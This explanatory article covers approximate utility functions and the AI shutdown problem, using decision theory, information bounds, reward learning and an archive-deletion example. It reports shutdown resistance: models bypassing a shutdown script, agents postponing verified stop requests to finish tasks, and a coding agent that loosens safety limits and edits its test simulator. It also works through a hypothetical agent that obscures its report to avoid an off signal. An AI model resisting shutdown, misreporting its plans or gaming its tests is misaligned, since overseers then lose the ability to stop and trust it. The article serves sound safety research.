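# Approximating the True Utility Function of an AI Agent

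## Utility, decisions and the shutdown model

The true utility function of an AI agent scores every outcome exactly as the agent's designer or user intends. An approximate utility function is the one the agent actually maximises, whether a designer wrote it or the agent learned it from data. The usual symbols are U for the true function and Û ("U-hat") for the approximation. Nobody can write U down in full, so the two differ somewhere, and the difference matters most when the agent is acting on a mistake and a person tries to stop it. Much of the formal work on approximate utility therefore developed around the shutdown problem, which is how to build useful agents that do not resist when people turn them off.

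### Utility, expected utility and policies

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. If the agent knew the result of every action, only the ranking would matter. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. If the top outcome's number rises from 5 to 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is more than the first.

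So the numbers have to reflect strength of preference, and the standard way to measure that is to ask about lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions, but work on shutdown has mostly assumed them, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean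 Utilities* (2025) describes a single utility function as the typical assumption in the field.

The 0 and the 1 in the travel example were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would come out at 4, and the traveller would make all the same choices. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes nothing, because the expected value changes in the same way:

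E[a·u + b] = a·E[u] + b

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change which option has the larger expected utility, as long as the same rescaling applies to every outcome. A designer can therefore put the zero point wherever it is convenient, and shutdown models usually assign zero to shutdown. Adding 5 to the utility of carrying on while leaving shutdown at 0 produces a different function and may change the agent's choice.

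Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a policy as a set of rules, one for each decision the agent will face. Each rule maps what the agent has observed by then to a choice. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility.

### The three-step model

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proposed a deliberately small model of shutdown, with three steps:

1. The agent makes a first decision, D1, from a finite set of actions D.
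2. A human leaves the agent on or signals shutdown. The signal H is either on or off.
3. The agent makes a second decision, D2, from the set D plus one further option, shutdown, with the symbol ⊥.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents at work into shutdown tests, still cites the 2015 paper for the definition of the problem.

The third step is the unusual one, because an ordinary device such as a kettle has no second decision and stops when somebody flips the switch. Nalisnick's *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture for the University of Amsterdam's *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023) course, draws the same contrast with traditional technology and describes D2 as an extra step in which the agent must agree to shut down. Soares and colleagues say that this agreement is easy to arrange for simple programs. Problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling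 the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building other agents that have no button.

Some existing systems ignore the shutdown signal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. These figures are hard to interpret. The models are no longer recent, and a DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions explain the resistance at least as well as a goal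 of staying on does.

Carey and Everitt argue that two decisions are enough to model an agent that works for hours, because at any moment D2 represents the decision the agent now faces and D1 represents everything it did before. They also add a variable for whether the system really stopped, since an agent might choose shutdown at D2 after launching other programs that keep running.

The utility function takes all three steps as input and returns a number:

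U : D × {on, off} × (D ∪ {⊥}) → ℝ

Soares and colleagues have no symbol for the true utility. They start from the programmers' first attempt at it, which they call "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". Nalisnick writes the utility people intend, U, and the utility the agent has, Û, over the same triples, so the two can be compared outcome by outcome.

To choose, the agent works backwards. It begins with the last step and asks, for every combination of a first decision d1 and a signal h, which second decision would score highest:

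d2\*(d1, h) = the d2 in D ∪ {⊥} that maximises U(d1, h, d2)

Having predicted its own later behaviour, it returns to the first step and picks the d1 with the highest expected utility, given those predictions:

d1\* = the d1 in D that maximises p(on | d1) · U(d1, on, d2\*(d1, on)) + p(off | d1) · U(d1, off, d2\*(d1, off))

The probabilities in the second formula depend on d1. The agent's first action can make an off signal more or less likely, and a maximiser takes that into account like any other consequence. In the formula, misleading the person with the switch is just another way to change a probability.

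There are alternatives to planning backwards through a sequence of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naïve planner sets off without asking whether he will stick to this plan, and ends up on the island for good. A sophisticated planner foresees this and has the crew tie him to the mast. Under a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent that prefers its prospects with the shutdown button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing. Thorstad lists backward induction among the theorem's assumptions and points out that some authors reject the principle. The dispute has little effect on the three-step model. Ulysses needs the rope because the song changes his preferences, but an expected-utility maximiser that keeps the same utility function throughout has no reason to abandon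 the plan that looked best at the start. It therefore makes the same choices whether it plans forwards or backwards.

### When disobedience does no harm

The expected utility of a first decision divides into three parts, according to what the human signals and how the agent responds. Nalisnick writes it this way, with the middle line summed over all second decisions other than shutdown:

E[U | d1] =

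p(on | d1) · E[U(d1, on, D2) | d1, on]  (signal on)

\+ p(off | d1) · Σ p(d2 | d1, off) · U(d1, off, d2)  (signal off, agent disobeys)

\+ p(off | d1) · p(⊥ | d1, off) · U(d1, off, ⊥)  (signal off, agent obeys)

If shutdown always scores 0, whatever came before it, the last line disappears. All the value, good or bad, then comes from the cases where the agent keeps going, with or without permission.

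Suppose also that the agent has the true U. Then the off switch hardly matters. At D2 the agent compares the expected utility of its best option for continuing with the 0 it gets for stopping. If continuing has negative expected utility, it shuts down, even if the human left it on. If it continues after an off signal, continuing must have positive expected utility, and is the better choice because U is the true function. Carey and Everitt reach the same view by considering how an agent is designed. They argue that a designer who knew U could simply build an agent that maximises it, which would make human instruction unnecessary, or at least much less useful.

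Besides the right utility function, the argument requires the agent's probabilities to be sound. An agent with perfect values but a false belief about the facts will carry on when it should stop, even though the person at the switch may know better. Shutdown also has to be harmless, which Carey and Everitt make a separate requirement called caution. Otherwise, an agent could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do damage, and then even an attentive overseer would leave it running.

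Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out from the user's behaviour what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. It shuts down exactly when shutting down is best for the user, so by the ideal-case argument nothing is wrong. But if the user's values change so that the user simply wants the chatbot to obey, the same behaviour scores −1 where shutdown would have scored 0. The ideal-case argument still holds, because U takes the signal as one of its inputs and can assign lower utility to any outcome in which the agent defies it. However, the example shows how much U must include before an agent can safely ignore a person.

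An agent that uses Û in place of U continues whenever the Û of continuing is above 0, even if the U is not. If Û is too low, the agent stops when it could have done something useful, which is only a waste. The error is dangerous when an outcome is better than shutdown under Û but worse under U, because the agent will then ignore an off signal that the human was right to send. Nalisnick concludes that people need to be able to shut the system down even when the agent expects positive utility from continuing. The usual first attempt at this is to give obedience and disobedience separate scores.

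### The archive example

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out its file archive. The agent's Û mostly tracks how much storage it frees, while the company's U also counts the loss of files that staff still need. At D1 the agent prepares a plan and reports it. At H a staff member either leaves the agent on or signals shutdown. At D2 the agent either carries out the plan or shuts down. No files are deleted before D2, so harm occurs only if the agent carries out the plan. Shutdown scores 0 under both functions. For simplicity, each function gives carrying out the plan the same score whether or not the staff member signals shutdown.

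| First decision | Û for going on | U for going on | Probability of an off signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed files only | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Bulk deletion | 10 | −20 | 0.9 |
| Bulk deletion, vaguely reported | 9 | −20 | 0.1 |
| False alarm | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

In "listed files only", the agent deletes the files on a list that staff have approved, and the approximation is exact for this action. In "bulk deletion", it deletes everything that looks old and reports this plainly, so the person at the switch nearly always objects. In the vaguely reported version, the agent makes the same deletion but writes a report that obscures its scale. Writing that report lowers Û by one point and reduces the chance of an off signal to one in ten. In "false alarm", the agent does a little tidying and sets off a warning that almost always leads staff to signal shutdown.

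The first case is an agent with the true U. Working backwards, it calculates that it would shut down after preparing either bulk deletion, scoring 0, and continue after the other two plans, scoring 4 and 1. It therefore chooses the listed files and gets 4. The off signal comes one time in ten, and the agent ignores it. If it had obeyed every off signal, its expected score would have been 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. On these figures, its disobedience is worth 0.4 to the company, which illustrates the ideal-case argument.

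For a plain Û-maximiser, whose function has no term for obedience, continuing scores higher than shutdown after all four plans. The off signal never changes its second decision, so the chance of receiving one doesn't affect the first. It compares 4, 10, 9 and 1 and chooses bulk deletion, openly reported. The vague report would lower its score by one point with no benefit, since it will ignore the signal anyway. By Û, it expects 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the cases where staff leave it on and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the cases where it disobeys, for a total of 10. The company gets −2 from the first group and −18 from the second, a total of −20, even though staff notice the problem and send the off signal nine times in ten.

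Thorstad would object that this agent ignores the evidence in a shutdown request. Someone who asks an agent to stop has probably noticed a problem, so the agent should raise its estimate that continuing will end badly, and may then prefer to stop. Whether this helps the company depends on why the agent scored bulk deletion at 10. Suppose Û penalises the loss of needed files, and the agent gave that score because it believed nobody needed the files it would delete. The shutdown request is then a good reason to doubt that belief, and the expected score could fall below 0. But if Û counts only storage, learning that somebody needs the files doesn't change the score. The fixed numbers in the table describe this second agent. Thorstad regards it as a strong assumption that an agent would care so little about human preferences that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.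 That may be right for catastrophes, but an agent could delete a needed archive with much less indifference to human preferences.

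## Why the true utility cannot be written down exactly

The archive table gave all of U in four numbers, one for each of the four plans. But if a real archive holds 300 files and the agent can keep or delete each one, there are 2^300 possible results, or about 2 × 10^90, and nobody can score those one at a time. The company has to give the agent something shorter, such as a rule, a set of examples or a record of what staff do, and the agent has to work out the rest. Several independent obstacles make the result differ from U, and there is also a serious argument that U doesn't exist.

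### How much information a safe approximation needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information Û must contain about U before a highly capable agent can safely maximise Û. In the paper's model, U gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1, regardless of how the outcome came about. The designer supplies Û, and the agent then learns how its environment works and carries out the policy with the highest expected Û.

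The mutual information I(U; Û) is the average number of bits by which seeing the approximation Û reduces uncertainty about the true utility U. If the agent builds Û from a message of k bits, k must be at least I(U; Û). The message can be program code, a rulebook or a file of human judgements, so the bound applies to both hand-written and learned functions.

To define "safe", Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot whose policy is an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that knows the world perfectly and maximises a random objective rearranges everything to suit a meaningless score, and the result is probably terrible. The safety threshold, t, lies between these two levels of performance. It is no higher than the expected U of the best policy someone could choose in complete ignorance. It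 is no lower than a baseline, b, which is the expected U from maximising the best uninformed objective, plus half a standard deviation. An agent whose expected U is below t counts as catastrophic. The bound is:

I(U; Û) ≥ (1/a) · D(t ‖ b)

D(t ‖ b) = t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Here it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The other factor depends on attainability, a. To compute a, we find the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about each outcome, average it over the environments that might be the real one, and take the largest of these averages. The agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so Û also has to rank the alternatives correctly, and 1/a is roughly the number of alternatives it must cover.

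Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits, and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Cutting attainability by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the bound by 10,000, but cutting the baseline by the same factor only roughly quadruples it, because D rises from 2.3 to about 9 bits.

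A simple special case shows why the factors multiply. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each is safe (score 1) with probability b and otherwise unsafe (score 0), and each is attainable with probability a = 1/L, where L is a whole number. All of these events are independent. A lottery gives the same probabilities. Every outcome gets a random label from 1 to L, we draw one label, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable.

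The designer has to write Û before the draw. Afterwards, the agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest Û. Û therefore determines one choice for each of the L labels, though the agent will use only one of them. Without any information about U, each choice would be safe with probability b. Raising that probability to t takes at least D(t ‖ b) bits about the outcomes with that label. Outcomes with different labels are independent, so bits about one label don't help with another, and each label needs its own. Doing better on some labels than others doesn't reduce the total, because D is convex, so the average number of bits per label is at least D evaluated at the average probability. The total is therefore at least L × D(t ‖ b). With the numbers above, this is 2.3 bits for each of a million labels, or 2.3 million bits.

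The general theorem also requires the scores of different outcomes to be independent, so learning one gives no information about any other. In the archive, knowing the company's verdict on deleting files 1 to 50 would not help predict its verdict on deleting files 1 to 51. This assumption is the weak point, because real preferences have much more structure. If every file had a fixed value and losses added up, 300 numbers would determine the scores of all 2^300 outcomes. Losses don't quite add up, since a company with two copies of a contract can safely lose either one but not both. Even so, a list of values with some rules about duplicates would be far shorter than 2^300 separate scores.

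Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem to address it. They divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same score and the scores of different cells are independent. An agent can then generalise perfectly within a cell but not beyond it. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now measures the chance of reaching a cell, which can be much higher than the chance of reaching any single outcome in it. They argue that this helps little in practice, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound is unchanged.

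That defence relies heavily on the extreme case. Suppose instead that each outcome in a cell independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A cell of three million outcomes then has a 95% chance of containing one that the agent can reach, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.5 bits. The archive is closer to this case, because "The listed files are gone and everything else is intact" covers an enormous number of detailed outcomes that differ only in trivia such as the timing of log entries. The agent can't produce most of them exactly, but it can almost certainly produce at least one. The size of the cells of equal value is harder to judge for an agent that runs a power grid for decades. A low bound removes one proof that Û is dangerous, but it doesn't show that Û is safe.

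The theorem also assumes that U is independent of what the environment makes possible, and that Û contains no information about the environment beyond what U contains. But a company knows a good deal about its own archive and doesn't have to plan for a million versions of it.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could patch the score, but there are too many such failures to list in advance.

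They propose refining Û while the agent works instead of fixing it in advance. The designer could watch the agent and give feedback, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could pick up clues about the designer's wishes from its surroundings. They also prove that an agent with limited powers of optimisation can benefit from even a very crude Û. An archive agent that can ask questions needs an answer only about the plan it is considering, which takes far fewer bits than a full contingency plan. But it also has to accept the new function. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent maximising one function normally has a reason to prevent that function from being replaced, because the replacement would score poorly under the current one. Online learning therefore reduces the information problem but relies on a cooperative agent, which researchers working on shutdown are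 trying to produce.

### Cases nobody thought of

Even with unlimited room to write, a designer can only include what they have thought of. Soares and colleagues give the example of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who in 2002 used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the algorithm's solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A short rule could have ruled this out, but nobody had thought of it.

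Economists study a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, but no real contract does. Marklund and colleagues cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield for comparing incomplete contracts to the objectives designers give AI systems. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. There are too many possible outputs for anyone to go through.

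Incomplete contracts work fairly well between people because law and custom fill the gaps. An archivist told to clear out old files will probably stop and ask on finding the founder's private letters, even though the instructions don't mention them. If the archivist throws the letters away and a dispute follows, a court can decide what the parties would have agreed to.

A contract can fail to mention the letters, but the utility function Û assigns a number to every outcome, including those its designer never considered. If Û counts freed storage, it gives the loss of the letters a small positive score. The company didn't intend that score, but the agent treats it exactly like the scores the company chose with care. To behave like the archivist, the agent would need something that supplies the implied terms, and the designer would have to build or train that too.

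### What behaviour reveals about preferences

A designer can try to infer U from people's choices instead of writing it down, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The agent observes a person's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function divides utility into amounts received at each step. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters for travellers' route preferences, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16% to 24%. An inferred approximation can therefore be useful, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show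 that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are infinite.

One ambiguity concerns the point at which the reward arrives. Suppose a clerk always backs up an old file and then deletes the original. Here are two explanations:

| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the file alone | 1 | 1 |
| Give the back-up command | 0 | 4 |
| Delete the original after backing up | 4 | 0 |
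| Abandon the job after backing up | 0 | −4 |

Rewards A and B both give a total of 4 for backing up and deleting, 1 for leaving the file alone and 0 for backing up and then abandoning the job. They predict the same behaviour as long as back-ups work. If the back-up system breaks, so that the command runs but makes no copy, the command is worthless under reward A and the best choice is to leave the file alone. It is still worth 4 under reward B, so an agent that learned B would keep running the command.

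The general form of this ambiguity is:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action (not the attainability of the earlier bound), s′ is the next state, β is the discount on future rewards, and Φ is any bounded function of the state. In the example, β is 1, and Φ is 4 while a backed-up file awaits deletion and 0 otherwise. Along any sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for the value at the start, which the person's choices can't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with a proof that, in the standard economic model, the choice of Φ is essentially the only ambiguity left once we know the discount and how the environment works. Observing the clerk in other environments, including one with a broken back-up system, could remove this ambiguity.

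When people make mistakes, observing more of their behaviour doesn't identify what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. It proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose a clerk never deletes old invoices. The clerk might value them, or might want them gone but keep putting it off. The clerk might also want nothing and act purely from habit, or be perfectly anti-rational and always choose the worst available action. Asking the clerk doesn't settle it, because the answer is more behaviour that the same pairs of reward function and planner can explain.

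The usual response to such a result is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a plain description of that behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly longer than the description. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another has no reward and a planner that always outputs the observed behaviour. Worse, reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible pair gives another pair that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple, but an agent that adopted the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

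They also argue, without proof, that a sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones because it must specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such facts.

Despite these results, people infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that observation alone can't supply these. If a designer builds some of them into the agent, it can again learn what people want from their behaviour. But if the designer assumes that the clerk is rational when the clerk is actually procrastinating, Û will place a high value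 on old invoices however long the agent watches.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly use more direct evidence. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million choices.

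Many choices carry much less. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people with limited attention. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, holds that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference in their rewards. Xing replaces this with:

log-odds = η + β · Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought. β now stands for attention, and η for habits such as preferring the familiar format. An even split can mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few people notice. If staff compare two archive plans and only the small print of one mentions that a shared folder will disappear, they may well split evenly, and under the standard model that split implies that the plans are equally good.

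Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and habit. For any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of habits fits the data exactly, so collecting more of the same comparisons doesn't help separate them. When attention (β) is low, the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/β², so halving attention quadruples the number, and at zero attention no number is enough.

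The ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Take three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B and hard to see next to A. The standard model has to fit all three results with one score per answer, and B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's.

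Besides comparisons, Marklund and colleagues list several other ingredients, including automatic tests and a "constitution", a written document of principles that a developer uses in training. A constitution can cover cases that no comparison covered, but it is an incomplete contract, and the model's interpretation of it also comes from training. Combining comparisons with a constitution can correct some errors of each, but the result is still an approximation. It is less clear how closely the information bound applies to such systems. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues note that such a model is not explicitly maximising an objective while in use. Whether it behaves as if it were is an open question.

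### Shutdown is hard to define too

A designer who can't write down everything an agent should do may also be unable to write down exactly how it should shut down. The three-step model represents shutdown with a single symbol, ⊥. Soares and colleagues assume for most of their paper that programmers already have a utility function for shutdown, but they call that assumption unrealistic.

For a program on a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world, shutdown can mean saving its state to disk and turning off the power. But suppose the agent has half built a building when the signal comes. If it releases control of all its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it must first dismantle the building, parts of it have to keep running and operating cranes for hours or days after people tried to stop it. Soares and colleagues add that any duty to dispose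 of dangerous materials invites solutions that defeat its purpose while still satisfying its wording.

The archive example avoided all this by assuming that no files disappear before D2 and that shutdown scores 0. Suppose instead that the signal comes when the agent has moved half the files to a new server and deleted the originals. Stopping immediately leaves staff with two half-archives and an index that matches neither. Finishing the move might be best, but an agent that wanted to ignore the signal would also prefer to finish what it was doing. The company would have to specify which tasks the agent may complete, for how long, and who decides. Any function that rewards shutdown depends on such a definition, so it is also an approximation, and it has to work when the rest of Û has already gone wrong.

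### Whether a true utility exists

So far we have assumed that U is a definite function that is hard to state or discover. A more radical view is that no utility function represents people's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Suppose the archive has room for either the founder's letters or thirty years of customer recordings, and the manager can't rank the two. If the manager is indifferent between them, adding a little free storage to the option of keeping the letters should make it the better option. But the manager may well find that keeping the letters with the extra storage is still neither better nor worse than keeping the recordings. No utility function can represent this. It would have to give the letters and the recordings the same number, and the letters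 with extra storage a larger one, which would rank that option above the recordings. More data or more careful thought won't necessarily settle the ranking, because the manager may have nothing further to discover.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that treating missing preferences as mistakes can weaken human control over an agent. The usual comparison procedure makes people choose even between options they can't compare, so they may choose at random and reverse themselves later. This makes them look irrational to the agent, which then has less reason to let them overrule it. The paper also argues that if obeying a shutdown instruction should outrank any amount of success at the task, ordinary numbers can't express that either, and it proposes ranked utilities instead.

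Groups raise a further problem, because a company's staff can disagree, and a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xing looked for such circular preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. In 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation was circular and so impossible to represent with one score per model. Sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, and the votes combine many people and many questions, so it isn't evidence that individuals have circular preferences. A single score per model described the crowd's choices fairly well, but it can't recover the separate considerations behind them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that when choices depend on three or more objectives,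 infinitely many different sets of objectives can fit the same comparisons.

Preferences also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions affects how people judge their own values, and that some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. If a staff member would give one answer before hearing a colleague's argument and another afterwards, it isn't obvious which answer U should record.

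This objection is probably right about many pairs of options, but people do have preferences about others. A person who can't rank the letters against the recordings can still prefer keeping either one to losing both. Û can be wrong about that preference, so "approximation" can mean agreement with the preferences people do have. Where they have none, Û can rank the options either way without error. For a group, U can represent the result of whatever procedure the group accepts for settling disagreements, and for changing preferences it can represent those held at a stated time. The company has to decide whose preferences count, and at what time, before anyone can measure how far Û is from U.

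The most important comparison in the three-step model is between continuing and shutting down. Everyone at the company would rank bulk deletion below shutdown, so a Û of 10 is an error however anyone fills the gaps in their preferences. In other cases, staff may be unable to rank a plan against stopping. The plan then has no true score, and regret, the true utility lost by acting on Û instead of U, has no definite value. If staff send an off signal in such a case, the agent learns what they have decided but gets no evidence of an existing preference.

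## Writing the approximate utility case by case

An approximate utility Û assigns a number to every combination of first decision, signal and second decision. It helps to sort these numbers into three cases: the human leaves the agent on, the human signals shutdown and the agent obeys, or the human signals shutdown and the agent carries on. Designers usually get the numbers for these cases from different sources, with very different amounts of evidence.

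### Three kinds of entry

When the signal is on, the number measures how well the agent does its job. A programmer can write the score by hand, as the archive company did by counting freed storage, or train a reward model on people's comparisons. These entries have the best evidence in the table, because agents do most of their work with permission and people can inspect the results. If an entry is too high, the agent pursues a bad plan until somebody stops it, and if it is too low, the agent passes over a useful plan or shuts down when nobody asked it to.

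When the signal is off and the agent obeys, the designer normally sets the number to a constant. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) gives a language model a stop action, also written ⊥, with a fixed reward that represents the value of passing the question to a human expert or a more capable model. The model stops when the expected value of continuing falls below that reward. The archive company could estimate a similar figure from the cost of having staff finish the job. But a single constant gives the same score to stopping before any files have moved and stopping halfway through a server migration. An error in the constant also affects what the agent does before anyone signals, because the agent can influence the signal.

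Designers often don't choose a value for the case where the agent disobeys an off signal. The archive's Û gave carrying out the plan the same score whether or not staff objected, so the plain Û-maximiser ignored every off signal. The same thing happens whenever a designer scores only the task, because the agent gets the same credit for finishing even after somebody has told it to stop.

Evidence about disobedience is also scarce. *ShutdownMod* ran 63,000 tests on seven models, inserting a request to stop into the record of an agent at work. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of computing tasks, and in 1.4% of tests on recorded sessions with real developers. The tests on the two benchmarks didn't execute the agents' commands, so they measure how often agents carry on but not how much good or harm results. The designer has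 to estimate the good or harm from cases the agent rarely or never produces.

In some of their explanations, the models seem to apply a task score to a case where it doesn't belong. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Across the three settings, models gave the task's priority as their reason in 12% to 26% of the cases where they didn't comply. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but an agent would behave this way if Û had no separate entry for disobedience.

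The agent also has to recognise which case it is in, because even perfect scores for the off signal do not help if it mistakes a real signal for a fake. When the agents in the tests could not check who had sent a request to stop, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, but stopped for only one of 32 fake requests planted in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. When the agents could verify a signature, Fable 5's failure rate on genuine requests fell to zero.

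### The zero point

Rescaling every entry in the table together is harmless, but shifting only the task entries can change whether the agent obeys. Suppose staff signal shutdown after the agent has prepared a bulk deletion. Carrying on scores 10 and shutting down scores 0, so the agent carries on. If the designer subtracts 12 from every task score, perhaps to penalize computing time, carrying on scores −2 and the agent shuts down. The four plans still have the same ranking, but all of them now score below 0, so the agent would also shut down if staff left it on.

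A change of units can have a similar effect if shutdown scores anything other than 0. Suppose an agent has prepared to delete the listed files, and continuing scores 4 while shutdown scores 5. The agent stops. If the designer measures storage in units half as large, continuing scores 8 while shutdown still scores 5, so the agent deletes the files.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved an extreme version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent dies when it stops receiving observations. It then collects no more rewards, so death is worth 0 even though nobody specified that value. If all rewards are positive, staying alive is worth more than 0 and the agent avoids any action that means certain death. If the designer only shifts the rewards so that they are all negative, staying alive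 is worth less than 0 and the agent chooses certain death as soon as it can.

Developers make a similar choice when they train language models to say "I don't know". No human sends a signal here, but the model must still compare carrying on with stopping. One common scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should abstain whenever p is below one half. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this scheme fixes the threshold at 50% regardless of how hard the questions are.

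In practice, training may not follow this arithmetic closely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and trained separate models with different rewards for abstaining. At −1, where abstaining was no better than a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a perfect maximiser would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%, but the number of questions answered fell abruptly. Raising the reward from −0.9 to 0 moved the theoretical threshold from 5% to 50% but made little consistent difference to behaviour. A designer who adjusts a shutdown score in small steps may therefore see no effect and then a very large one.

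Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Staff comparisons could teach such a model that deleting the listed files is better than bulk deletion, but not whether either is better than leaving the archive alone. If the designer then gives shutdown a score of 0, the agent will compare its plans' scores with an arbitrary number.

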